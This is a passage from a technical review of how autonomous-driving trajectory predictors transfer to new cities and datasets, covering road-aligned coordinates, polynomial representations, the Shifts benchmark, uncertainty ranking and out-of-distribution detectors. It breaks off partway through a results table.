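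A model of this kind also needs driving data from a city before it can learn that city's list of numbers, so it has no list for a city it has never seen. It can serve many known cities with one network, which is useful to a company with a growing fleet.

### Choosing data instead of pooling everything

UniTraj's results on transfer have held up in a much larger comparison. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) tested all 552 ordered pairs of 24 vehicle and pedestrian datasets to see whether they could predict, before training a model, how well it would transfer.

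One method trains a single network on all the datasets to compress each road user's track and surroundings into 32 numbers. It then describes each dataset by a normal distribution over those numbers and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each pair. Models tended to transfer better between datasets with a smaller divergence, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning.

Unlike an ordinary distance, this divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. For two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3, it is 0.65 from the narrow one to the wide one and 2.90 from the wide one to the narrow one. It can therefore represent the asymmetric results in UniTraj's table, where a model trained on Waymo performs fairly well on nuScenes but one trained on nuScenes fails on Waymo.

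Westny and colleagues conclude that developers should pretrain on the most relevant datasets rather than on everything available. They cite work in which irrelevant or poor data made models worse, and note that the limited computing power in a car rules out very large networks. UniTraj's results fit this advice. Pooling never did much harm, but adding the other datasets to Waymo's large one did not improve results on Waymo's own data.

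Recent papers still report gains from pooling data, but their evidence has the same gap. *MAVEN-T* (2026) finds that joint training on three datasets reduces the largest performance drop between them to 12.3%, but the model has then trained on data from all three, so the result doesn't show how well it would perform on a new dataset.

In *UniPlanner*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closer to a real transfer by using more than 3 million pairs of past and future paths from Waymo and Lyft recordings to guide a planner that trains and drives on nuPlan. They report closed-loop scores 2% to 4% higher. They expected this to work because they consider driving patterns nearly the same in every dataset, but by their own counts, left turns make up 28% of the Waymo paths and 9% of the Lyft paths.

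Selecting data by similarity would suit a company entering a new city, which could train on data from whichever of its existing cities is most like the new one. It would still need some recorded traffic from the new city, because Westny and colleagues' method compares datasets by the movements recorded in them.

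## Isolating road layout, and representations that depend less on it

Real cities differ in many ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the transfer loss comes from road layout alone. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) instead divides about 45,000 scenarios from a single dataset, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, in several ways. In each division, the training and test scenarios differ in one chosen property, while the recording equipment, labelling software and file format stay the same.

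### Holding out unusual road layouts

To divide the scenarios by road layout, Navarro and colleagues turn each map into a graph, which is a set of points with links between them, and describe the graph by its heat trace. If one puts heat on a point and lets it spread along the links, the amount left there after a time t depends on how well connected the point is. The heat trace adds up these amounts over all starting points:

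h(t) = Σ_j exp(−tλ_j),

where the λ_j are the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links. Small values of t reflect local features such as a fork, and large values reflect the overall shape of the network.

A clustering algorithm then groups scenarios with similar descriptors into ten clusters. Each scenario gets a silhouette score of (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other scenarios in its cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. For example, if a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75. The clusters with the highest scores, which are compact and far from the others, become the test set, which contains about 15% of the scenarios.

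The table gives brier-minFDE for four transformer-based predictors and a naive network that receives only the past movement of the vehicle it predicts, with no map or data on other road users. For comparison, the last column shows how much the error changes between validation and test data when the split is random.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Familiar layouts | Held-out layouts | Change | Change with random split |
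|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 1.5 | 3.22 | 4.15 | +28.7% | −0.6% |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 | 4.34 | 5.06 | +16.7% | +0.9% |
| Wayformer | 15.1 | 3.20 | 3.45 | +7.9% | +0.5% |
| MTR (reduced) | 27.2 | 3.77 | 4.05 | +7.3% | 0.0% |
| Naive | 0.6 | 8.41 | 8.05 | −4.2% | +1.2% |

Changing the road layout alone raises the error, with the same cities and recording cars on both sides of the split. Among the four transformers, the error rises less for larger networks. But the four also differ in design, and in Feng and colleagues' transfers between datasets the small AutoBot often did best.

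Measured on final distance alone, AutoBot's error rises by 36.6% on held-out layouts, which is more than the table shows. The score in the table also includes a confidence penalty, which is 0.69 on both familiar and held-out layouts. Adding the same amount to both scores makes the percentage rise smaller. A model incurs a penalty of 0.69 if it always gives each of its six paths a probability of one sixth.

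The experiment measures a move from complicated roads to simple ones. The training roads include dense junctions and parking areas, while the held-out roads are mostly long corridors with few crossings. The naive predictor's error is slightly lower on these corridors, which suggests that they are somewhat easier to predict. The increases in error in the table may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar roads. A company entering a new city would probably worry more about the opposite move, to junctions more complicated than any in its training data.

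Each model also trained only once per split. A single run can't separate the effect of the shift from chance, although Navarro and colleagues write that it makes all the differences attributable to the shift. The problem may be large. The naive predictor's error is about 11.3 with the random split but 8.4 and 8.1 on the two parts of the road-layout split. Both splits divide the same scenarios, so the difficulty of the roads can't explain a drop of a quarter. Either the training runs turned out very differently by chance, or leaving out the corridors somehow improved training.

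Besides road layout, the benchmark varies the number of irrelevant road users in the scene and how safety-critical the scene is for the automated car. Averaged over all five models, the error rises by 11% for road layout, 20% for irrelevant road users and 9% for safety-criticality. The benchmark does not yet include geographic transfer, though Navarro and colleagues name it as a possible addition.

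### Quality and stability

Navarro and colleagues summarise the three tests in two scores. Both start from the ratio

ρ = error of the reference / error of the model,

calculated separately for familiar and held-out scenarios. The geometric mean of the two ratios gives a score for each metric, and averaging over five metrics and three tests gives the final score. For quality, the reference is the naive predictor. For stability, it is the same model trained and tested on the random split.

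On the road-layout test, for example, Wayformer's quality ratios for brier-minFDE are 8.41/3.20 = 2.63 and 8.05/3.45 = 2.33, with a geometric mean of 2.48. Its average over all five metrics is 2.02, partly because its predicted paths come too close to other vehicles slightly more often than the naive predictor's do. The table averages the published scores over the three tests, and its last column leaves out the road-layout test.

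| Model | Quality | Stability | Stability without road layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 |

The quality and stability rankings are nearly the reverse of each other, although Navarro and colleagues point out that the formulas allow one model to lead on both. A plausible reason is that accurate predictors use the map and the surrounding traffic, so their accuracy can drop more when these change, while the naive predictor uses neither. As in the home comparison, a poor model can look robust.

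But the reversal also depends heavily on the naive predictor's unexplained stability of 1.19 on road layout, which means that it did better with the shift than without it. If that test is excluded, the naive predictor falls from first place in stability to fourth, and Wayformer, which has the highest quality, moves up to second.

Stability also doesn't directly measure how much error rises from familiar to held-out roads, because half of it depends on familiar roads. MTR's error is 7.3% higher on the held-out roads, yet its stability score of 1.01 on road layout suggests no loss. The errors themselves are more useful for choosing a predictor, and Wayformer has the lowest error of the five on the held-out roads.

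### Road-aligned coordinates

If unfamiliar road shapes cause errors, one remedy is to remove the shape from the input. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023) do this in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* by describing each position relative to the lane. In these Frenet coordinates, s is the distance travelled along the lane's centreline and d is the sideways distance from it. A car that follows its lane through a bend then has the same coordinates as one on a straight road.

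Suppose a centreline runs from (0, 0) to (20, 0) and then bends left, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A car is at (25.2, 8.6), with all distances in metres. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Subtract the position of the bend from the car's position, which gives (5.2, 8.6).
2. Project this onto the direction of the lane: 0.6 × 5.2 + 0.8 × 8.6 = 10. The car is 10 metres past the bend, so s = 20 + 10 = 30.
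3. Take the cross product for the sideways distance: 0.6 × 8.6 − 0.8 × 5.2 = 1. The car is one metre to the left of the centreline, so d = 1.

For the third step, the formula that Ye and colleagues give uses a dot product to decide which side the car is on. This must be a mistake, since a dot product shows whether the car is ahead of or behind a point. They also shift s so that every track starts at zero. The network predicts in these coordinates, and the reverse conversion turns its output into map positions.

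The method needs a reference lane, and a junction has several possible ones. Ye and colleagues choose the lane closest to the car's past track and most similar to it in shape. This can select the wrong lane when a car has not yet begun to turn, because its past track fits the lane going straight on just as well.

They tested the method on the first Argoverse dataset, splitting it on a principle similar to that of ControlledShifts. They calculated 21 features of each scenario, such as how sharply the lane bends, and sorted the scenarios into ten clusters. They used seven clusters for training and validation and the other three for testing. The table gives the average distance error, in metres, of the best of six predicted paths over three seconds.

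| Predictor | Familiar roads | Held-out roads | Familiar, road-aligned | Held-out, road-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.715 | 0.765 | 0.722 | 0.733 |
| WIMP | 0.751 | 0.831 | 0.760 | 0.772 |
| HiVT | 0.764 | 0.860 | 0.776 | 0.788 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.634 | 1.969 | 0.828 | 0.998 |

Lane coordinates benefit the three neural networks in the table overall, lowering their error on held-out roads by 4% to 8% and raising it on familiar roads by only about 1%. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies paths from similar training examples, improves far more on held-out roads, but its error on familiar roads rises by 31%. The lane coordinates seem to remove details that help when the same road shapes return. Ye and colleagues consider this loss necessary for better generalisation.

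### The same coordinates between Miami and Pittsburgh

A change of city is a harder test than a change of road shape, and road-aligned coordinates help less there. *STraj* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2025) trained predictors in Miami or Pittsburgh and tested them in the other city. It, too, used the first Argoverse dataset, and it compared its own method with that of Ye and colleagues. The table gives minADE_k in metres.

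| Move | Predictor | k | No adjustment | Road-aligned | STraj | Trained in target city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami to Pittsburgh | LaneGCN | 1 | 2.32 | 2.23 | 1.96 | 1.50 |
| | LaneGCN | 6 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.26 | 0.87 |
| | HPNet | 1 | 2.05 | 1.79 | 1.55 | 1.40 |
| | HPNet | 6 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Pittsburgh to Miami | LaneGCN | 1 | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 1.72 |
| | LaneGCN | 6 | 2.08 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 0.87 |
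| | HPNet | 1 | 2.74 | 2.63 | 2.56 | 1.64 |
| | HPNet | 6 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 1.26 | 0.79 |

Road-aligned coordinates recover an average of about 17% of the transfer loss, measured against predictors trained in the target city. They recover 44% in the best case and slightly increase the error in two of the eight comparisons. LaneGCN's best-of-six error rose by only 7% on Ye and colleagues' held-out roads, but in Pittsburgh its error is 54% higher when it is trained in Miami than when it is trained in Pittsburgh. Much of the loss between these cities therefore seems to come from something other than the shape of the lanes.

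STraj recovers about 36% on average, but it trains on scenes from the target city, so it isn't a zero-shot method. The future paths in those scenes are withheld, and STraj uses the predictor's own output in their place. It starts by hiding some of the lanes and road users in each scene and training the network to reconstruct the missing features. After each pass through the data, it keeps a predicted path as a training target only if the predictor is fairly confident in it and an earlier pass gave a similar one. It also trains the network to produce similar features for vehicles with similar paths in both cities.

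When LaneGCN is moved from Miami to Pittsburgh, the reconstruction lowers the top path's error from 2.32 to 2.26 metres, the self-made targets lower it to 2.09, and the last component lowers it to 1.96. When LaneGCN is moved from Pittsburgh to Miami, STraj raises the same error from 2.68 to 2.89 metres. This may be because the Pittsburgh model is much less accurate to begin with, so its own predictions make poor targets.

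The practical case for this setting is weak. Zhang and colleagues justify it by the cost of annotating paths, but a company with recordings from the target city could train on what the drivers did next.

### Curves instead of lists of points

Road-aligned coordinates leave the path and the map as long lists of points, whose spacing and noise differ between datasets. Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, replaced these lists with smooth curves. Their model is called EP, for "Everything Polynomial". It describes five seconds of past movement by a polynomial of degree 5, six seconds of future movement by one of degree 6, and each piece of lane by one of degree 3. The curve has the form

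p(τ) = Σ_k C(n, k) τ^k (1 − τ)^(n−k) w_k,

where τ runs from 0 to 1 along the curve, n is the degree, C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient and the w_k are n + 1 control points that determine the curve's shape. At ten positions per second, five seconds of movement take 100 numbers as a list, but only 12 as six control points. A lane also gets nearly the same control points whether the map stores a point every metre or every half metre.

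The curves lose very little detail. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, found that a polynomial of degree 6 fits eight seconds of vehicle movement in the Waymo data with average errors of about 4 centimetres lengthways and 2 centimetres sideways, which are small compared with the prediction errors.

Yao and colleagues trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo data in a common format, with five seconds of history and a test horizon of 4.1 seconds. They included two predictors that use lists of points, QCNet and Forecast-MAE. EP-F concentrates on the vehicle it has to predict, as Forecast-MAE does, while EP-Q learns to predict several paths for every road user, as QCNet does. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) then trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2. The table gives minADE_1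 in metres. Its results for this reverse direction come from Yao's 2026 dissertation, which retrained QCNet under a fairer limit on map size.

| Move | Model | Error on source | Error on target | Rise over source | Excess over target-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 to Waymo | QCNet | 0.902 | 1.315 | 0.413 | 0.492 |
| | Forecast-MAE | 0.989 | 1.744 | 0.755 | 0.855 |
| | EP-F | 1.082 | 1.316 | 0.234 | 0.490 |
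| | EP-Q | 1.161 | 1.139 | −0.022 | 0.318 |
| Waymo to Argoverse 2 | QCNet | 0.823 | 1.659 | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| | Forecast-MAE | 0.889 | 1.614 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| | EP-F | 0.826 | 1.524 | 0.698 | 0.442 |
| | EP-Q | 0.821 | 1.464 | 0.643 | 0.303 |

Whether the models are trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2 or the reverse, EP-Q has the most accurate top path. With six predicted paths, QCNet is slightly more accurate on Waymo, with an error of 0.516 metres against EP-Q's 0.530, but EP-Q is more accurate on Argoverse 2, with 0.611 metres against 0.678. EP-Q has 0.3 million parameters, compared with QCNet's 7.6 million.

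Whether EP-Q is less accurate than QCNet on familiar data depends on the dataset. When both are trained on Argoverse 2, EP-Q's top-path error there is 29% higher, but on Waymo the two models' errors are equal.

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt also ran the test in reverse, training on Waymo and testing on Argoverse. They expected better transfer because the Waymo training set is more than twice as large, but the errors of QCNet and both EP models rose much more than before. They suggest that the Argoverse task is harder and its data noisier. The models were given five seconds of Waymo history instead of the original 1.1, so many of the difficult manoeuvres have already happened when the prediction starts. Yao's dissertation adds that the training settings, which came from Argoverse 2, may not suit Waymo.

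The last column supports the first explanation. EP-Q's error is higher than that of a model trained on the target dataset by almost the same amount in both directions, 0.318 and 0.303 metres. Its error seems not to rise on Waymo only because Waymo is easier for it. The two figures are close partly by chance, since the Argoverse-trained reference had fewer samples, and QCNet still loses more when it moves from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than in the other direction. But much of the apparent difference between directions comes from comparing each model's error on the new dataset with its error on the dataset it was trained on.

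### Separating the curves from other advantages

EP-Q is smaller than QCNet as well as using curves, and its size alone might prevent overfitting. Yao and colleagues therefore shrank the two rival networks to about EP's size, and report that EP still transferred better. The way a model is trained also affects its error. When EP learns only from the one vehicle it has to predict in each scene, its error on Waymo is 1.361 metres, compared with 1.139 for EP-Q. That 0.222-metre difference is larger than the 0.176 metres between QCNet and EP-Q.

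A later experiment isolates the effect of the curves better. In *EP-Diffuser*, Yao, Bouzidi and colleagues (2025) built a model that generates whole traffic scenes by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained one version with polynomial curves and an almost identical one with lists of points, both on Argoverse 2. On that dataset, the polynomial version's distance error was 20% higher (0.398 metres against 0.331). On Waymo, which neither version had trained on, its error was 24% lower (0.348 metres against 0.458). The Waymo test covers a shorter period, so the errors can only be compared within each dataset.

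Models that don't use polynomials can also transfer well. OptTrajDiff, which uses lists of points and has four times as many parameters as EP-Diffuser, had an even lower error on Waymo, at 0.310 metres. But EP-Diffuser's scenes scored higher on a measure of realism that combines plausible movement, interactions and staying on the road.

All these tests change the dataset as well as the city. No polynomial model was trained in one city and tested in another from the same dataset. The polynomials may help mainly by compensating for differences in noise and map format between datasets. A company that records every city with the same equipment would not face those differences.

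### Starting from constant velocity

Huang, Tompkins and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Single Source Domain Generalisation in Trajectory Prediction*, put the prior knowledge into the output. Their starting point is a path that continues at the current speed and direction, and the network learns only the correction:

predicted path = constant-velocity path + learned correction.

They call the first term a motion prior. It is a fixed starting path, whereas Schlauch and colleagues use informative priors over a network's weights to encode the drivable area. If people in a new place walk faster, the starting path is also faster, but an ordinary network may have learned the typical step length of its training data.

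Most of the evidence concerns pedestrians. Huang and colleagues trained on one of five recorded scenes and tested on each of the others, which gives 20 transfers. The motion prior cut the average error of the best of 20 predicted paths from 0.89 to 0.49 metres. The error fell in 18 transfers and rose slightly in the other two, both to the same scene. They lowered the average further, to 0.44 metres, by rotating the starting path to several angles during training and using the one closest to the true path, so that the network doesn't have to learn turns caused by the local surroundings.

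An artificial test shows that speed is a large part of the problem. For simulated people moving steadily at 5 metres per second, the ordinary network's error was 8.42 metres, and the motion prior reduced it to 2.08. The constant-velocity rule alone would have made no error here, so the remaining error came from the learned corrections.

The only vehicle test is a transfer from nuScenes to recordings by the ride-hailing company Lyft. The prior reduced the average error over six seconds from 85.2 to 25.7 metres, which is still far too large for driving. The errors come largely from a change in sampling rate. nuScenes has two positions per second and the Lyft data ten, so a network that has learned how far a car moves in half a second predicts far too much movement for each tenth of a second. The prior partly corrects for this mismatch, so the improvement is little evidence that it helps in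 a new city. Huang and colleagues' main comparisons are all transfers, so they don't show how much the prior reduces accuracy on familiar data.

Constant velocity in ordinary coordinates is also a poor starting path for a car on a bend, because it leads straight off the road. In Frenet coordinates, the same rule would keep the car moving along the lane at its current speed, and the network would have to learn only the departures from that motion.

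## Recognising when a predictor is outside its training cities

Pooled data, road-aligned coordinates and polynomial curves can all lower the error in a new city, but some predictions there will still be badly wrong. If the car were warned about them, it could slow down or ask a remote operator for help. An accurate predictor doesn't necessarily provide that warning. It might be accurate in 95% of the scenes in a new city without indicating which scenes make up the other 5%, while a less accurate predictor might assign high uncertainty to nearly all of its mistakes.

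The car's map already shows when it is in a new city, so a detector should instead give each scene a score that is high when the prediction is likely to be wrong.

### Moscow for training, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor for testing

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark for both abilities in *Shifts*, using 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. A predictor receives five seconds of movement and predicts the next five.

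| Use | Cities | Weather | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | Dry | 388,406 |
| Familiar test | Moscow | Dry | 26,865 |
| Shifted development set | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | Dry, rain, snow | 9,569 |
| Shifted test | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | Dry, rain, sleet, snow | 9,939 |

City and weather change together here, so a higher error in the shifted test could come from either. However, at least 79% of the shifted test scenes are dry, which limits how much the weather can matter. By the published counts, 5,726 scenes in the test split have rain, sleet or snow. The benchmark leaves out the 3,669 from Moscow, so at most 2,057 can be from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. The baseline predictors receive only a map and the states of road users, with no weather data. Rain can affect their predictions only by changing how people drive or how well the sensors track road users.

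The baselines are ensembles of up to five networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Malinin and colleagues used two designs, a simple behaviour-cloning network (BC) and a deep imitative model (DIM), which seems to produce more varied paths. Each network generates ten paths, and every network scores the paths from all the networks. The ensemble keeps the five paths with the highest average log-probability, and its uncertainty about the scene is the negative of their average score.

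The table gives the average distance error, in metres, of the best of the five paths.

| Design | Networks | Moscow | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1 | 0.829 | 1.084 | 31% |
| BC | 5 | 0.777 | 1.014 | 31% |
| DIM | 1 | 0.759 | 0.942 | 24% |
| DIM | 5 | 0.728 | 0.918 | 26% |

An ensemble of five networks is more accurate than a single network everywhere, but in the new cities its error rises by about the same percentage as the single network's. In the development set, where two of the three places are in Russia, the ensembles' error rises less, by 16% for BC and 9% for DIM.

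These figures compare each model with its own error in Moscow. Malinin and colleagues did not report results for a model trained in the target cities, although the full dataset has 19,349 training scenes from Ann Arbor that could be used to train one. Yandex favoured scenes in which its predictor had made mistakes, so the errors are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary drive.

### The error-retention curve

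Malinin and colleagues test the uncertainty scores by imagining that a perfect human helper takes over scenes from the predictor, starting with the most uncertain, and reduces the error on each to zero. The error-retention curve shows the average error over all scenes as the share left to the predictor falls from 100% to zero.

Suppose the errors in five scenes are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 5.0 metres. A perfect ranking puts the scene with the 5.0-metre error first in line for handover. The example ranking in the table puts the scene with the 2.0-metre error first, followed by those with errors of 5.0, 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5 metres.

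| Share kept | Perfect ranking | Example ranking | Random ranking (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.60 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

A smaller area is better, but it can result from better predictions as well as a better ranking. Halving every error would halve the area without changing the ranking. Dividing by the area for a random ranking, which is always half the average error, removes this effect. The example ranking then scores 0.74, where 1 is no better than chance and 0.60 is the best possible for these five errors.

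On the full Shifts test set, the BC ensemble has an average error of 1.082 metres, with each predicted path weighted by its confidence. Ranking the predictions at random would give an area under the error-retention curve of 0.541. Ranking them by the ensemble's uncertainty gives 0.258, which is 0.48 times the random value. The same ratio for the DIM ensemble is 0.55, so both ensembles rank their errors much better than chance.

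The ranking is almost as good in the new cities. Malinin and colleagues report separate areas for familiar and shifted scenes, using a version of NLL that grows roughly with the square of the distance, so large mistakes dominate. Relative to a random ranking, the BC ensemble's area is 0.32 in Moscow and 0.35 in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor (lower is better). DIM's areas are 0.52 and 0.58.

It may be possible to train directly for a better ranking. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) trains the Shifts baselines with an extra loss that encourages their uncertainty to align with their error.

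### Ranking errors without recognising the city

The same uncertainty scores barely distinguish Moscow from the other cities. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. The BC ensemble reaches 52.1% and the DIM ensemble 50.9%, where chance is 50%. The best version Malinin and colleagues tried reaches 54.5%.

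A suggested reason the shift is hard to detect is that driving is inherently unpredictable in every city. A car approaching a junction in Moscow is harder to predict than a parked car in Ann Arbor. In the test split, 433,576 vehicles are labelled as stationary, more than the 413,920 labelled as moving forward, and a stationary car looks much the same anywhere. A useful warning score should stay low for a stationary car even in a new city, although this lowers the score's AUROC.

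*Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) separates inherent from epistemic uncertainty by measuring how much the possible models disagree. Suppose two networks each assign 50% to a left turn and 50% to a right turn. The total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is inherent. If instead one network assigns 100% to a left turn and the other 100% to a right turn, their average is still 50% for each, but the whole bit now comes from disagreement. It is therefore epistemic, which suggests a lack of training data.

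In the weather-forecast part of their benchmark, Malinin and colleagues found that disagreement between networks and plain confidence suit different purposes. When they classified rain and cloud in unfamiliar climates, the best measure of disagreement detected the shift with an AUROC of 83.7%, compared with 66.2% for plain confidence. Plain confidence was slightly better at finding errors. The traffic baselines use average scores rather than disagreement. A variant that also subtracts the spread between networks does no better at detecting the new cities, at 51.4% for BC and 51.2% for DIM.

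In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) trained one module to detect out-of-distribution scenes and another to estimate the size of the prediction error. The detector learns which regions of the predictor's feature space the training scenes occupy and flags scenes outside them. Its AUROC on Shifts is 56.8%.

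### Forecasting the past

A Gaussian-process last layer has to be part of the predictor from the start. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, instead add a detector to a finished predictor and leave its predictions unchanged. A natural warning sign would be the size of the prediction error, but the car can't calculate this until the future has happened. De Vita and colleagues therefore test the model on movement that the car has already observed:

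1. Freeze the encoder, the part of the predictor that turns a scene into features.
2. Split the observed track into an earlier and a later half. On Shifts these have 12 and 13 positions.
3. Stretch both halves to 25 positions by interpolation, to match the lengths that the predictor expects.
4. Train a new decoder on the familiar data to predict the later half from the encoder's features of the earlier half and the surrounding scene. Its loss, L_past, is the negative log-likelihood of the later half.
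5. In use, calculate this loss for each new scene and then its gradient, which shows how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input h of the decoder's last layer.

The warning score is the length of the gradient:

S = ‖∇_h L_past‖.

The gradient can reveal more than the loss itself, as a simple case shows. Suppose the decoder predicts a position as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the true position is one metre from its mean. Up to a constant, the loss is ln σ + 1/(2σ²), and its slope with respect to the predicted position is 1/σ². For a confident prediction with σ = 0.5 metres, the loss is 1.31 and the slope is 4. For a vague one with σ = 2 metres, they are 0.82 and 0.25. The losses are fairly close, while the slopes differ by a factor of 16, so the gradient singles out confident mistakes. This may be part of the reason for the results on Shifts:

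| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DIM ensemble | 50.9% |
| BC ensemble | 52.1% |
| Wiederer and colleagues | 56.8% |
| Loss from forecasting the past | 51.0% |
| Its gradient for all the decoder's and encoder's weights | 58.7% |
| Its gradient at the last layer | 71.0% |

The tests on the first Argoverse dataset involve unfamiliar manoeuvres instead of unfamiliar cities. De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the training data and treated the missing manoeuvre as the shift. The gradient detector scores 71.3%, 70.3% and 79.2% respectively, compared with 61.0%, 55.2% and 70.8% for the best of three standard anomaly detectors.

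These Argoverse results are less reliable than they look. They vary considerably between training runs, and the manoeuvres removed from training often have smaller gradients than the familiar ones, whereas the method assumes they will have larger ones. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to training that did not converge properly after they removed so many paths. If most unfamiliar scenes score lower, an AUROC above 70% seems to require treating low scores, rather than high ones, as the sign of an unfamiliar scene. A company could not know to do this without labelled examples of the shift.

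### What a warning would mean

An AUROC of 71% is far above the earlier results on Shifts, but a detector at that level would still be unreliable for a single scene. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar scenes would catch only about 19% of unfamiliar ones.

Weather alone cannot explain the detector's AUROC of 71%. If the detector recognised every wet scene in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor but did no better than chance on the dry ones, its AUROC would be at most about 60%, because at least 79% of the scenes are dry. This assumes that every scene counts equally. The detector must therefore also respond to something in the dry scenes, such as road layout, driving habits or tracking noise. Testing it on dry scenes from Ann Arbor and on the unused snowy scenes from Moscow would measure the effects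 of city and weather separately.

De Vita and colleagues report only AUROC on Shifts, with no error-retention curve, so their results don't show whether the flagged scenes have larger prediction errors. The detector may be flagging unusual scenes that the predictor handles well. For example, a driver who brakes oddly and then continues straight could trigger the detector even if the predictor gets the next five seconds right.

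The score could also miss the errors that matter most, because it is based only on past movement. A car waiting to turn left in Pittsburgh would probably not raise the score, even if a predictor trained in Boston wrongly expected it to give way. An ensemble could miss such errors too, since networks trained on the same Boston data may all make the same mistake.

The detector's link to danger is clearer in a simple driving simulator. De Vita and colleagues trained it on 10,000 collision-free runs, then tested it on 1,000 safe runs and 1,000 that ended in a collision. One second before impact, it separated safe runs from collisions with an AUROC of 96.1% at intersections and 95.8% at roundabouts. The best alternative reached 67.9% and 91.1%. The calculation takes three to four milliseconds, which is fast enough for use in a car. But one second leaves very little time to react, and a collision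 course may be visible in the movement even when the location is familiar.

### Planning for the worst case

The Shifts ensembles grew out of a planner that uses disagreement to choose its path. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, call it robust imitative planning. Each network k in the ensemble estimates log q_k(y | x), the log-probability that a human driver would take path y in scene x. The variance of these values across the networks serves as the warning signal. The cautious version of the planner then chooses

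y* = arg max over y of [min over k of log q_k(y | x)],

with an extra term that favours paths towards the destination. It judges every path by the network that rates it lowest.

Suppose three networks give cutting across a roundabout scores of −1, −1 and −10, and give going round it scores of −4, −5 and −4. Cutting across has the better average, −4.0 against −4.3. But its worst score is −10, against −5 for going round, so the cautious planner goes round. The variance of the scores is 18 for cutting across and 0.2 for going round.

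Filos and colleagues trained planners in one town of the CARLA simulator and tested them in closed loop on situations missing from that town. The table gives the share of trips completed without an infraction.

| Score used for each path | Roundabouts | Unusual turns | Hills | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 20.0% | 74.3% | 70.0% | 47.1% |
| Highest in the ensemble | 6.0% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 50.9% |
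| Average | 38.0% | 84.3% | 97.5% | 64.5% |
| Lowest | 42.0% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 62.7% |

The gain comes from how the planner combines the networks, since an ensemble that relies on its most optimistic network does worse at roundabouts than a single network. Averaging the networks works about as well as relying on the most pessimistic one. But even the most cautious planner fails on 58% of its roundabout trips, so caution does not remove the need to learn how to drive through them.

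For such cases, Filos and colleagues propose handing control to a human when the ensemble's variance passes a threshold. For each method, they recorded the uncertainty four seconds before each of 50 crashes. They found that the ensemble's variance was a useful warning but a single network's negative log-likelihood was not. Their planner can also learn from what the human does next. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, though they warn that it needs many and may forget earlier skills.

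This evidence comes from moving from a simulated town without roundabouts to one with them, a much larger change than most moves between cities. Filos and colleagues also report lower errors than earlier methods on real recordings from Boston and Singapore, but they note that they could not guarantee that the data in that test differed in distribution from the training data. The standard nuScenes training set contains both cities.

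### Switching to a simpler predictor

An uncertainty estimate can also improve the predictions. In *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*, Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues (2022) compared two leading predictors on Argoverse, nuScenes, Shifts and Interaction, and used a new uncertainty estimate to improve performance across datasets.

*Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) switches between a neural network and the constant-velocity rule. A second network, the router, scores both predictions, and the system uses the higher-scoring one.

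The router learns while the predictor is still in training. For each scene, the training program compares the predictor's current output and the constant-velocity path with the true path, and labels the closer one as better. The predictor is poor at first and improves later, so the router gets many examples of both outcomes without any data from the target dataset.

The table gives the average error, in metres, of the best of six predicted paths, or of the single constant-velocity path.

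| Predictor | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR alone | 6.85 | 5.03 |
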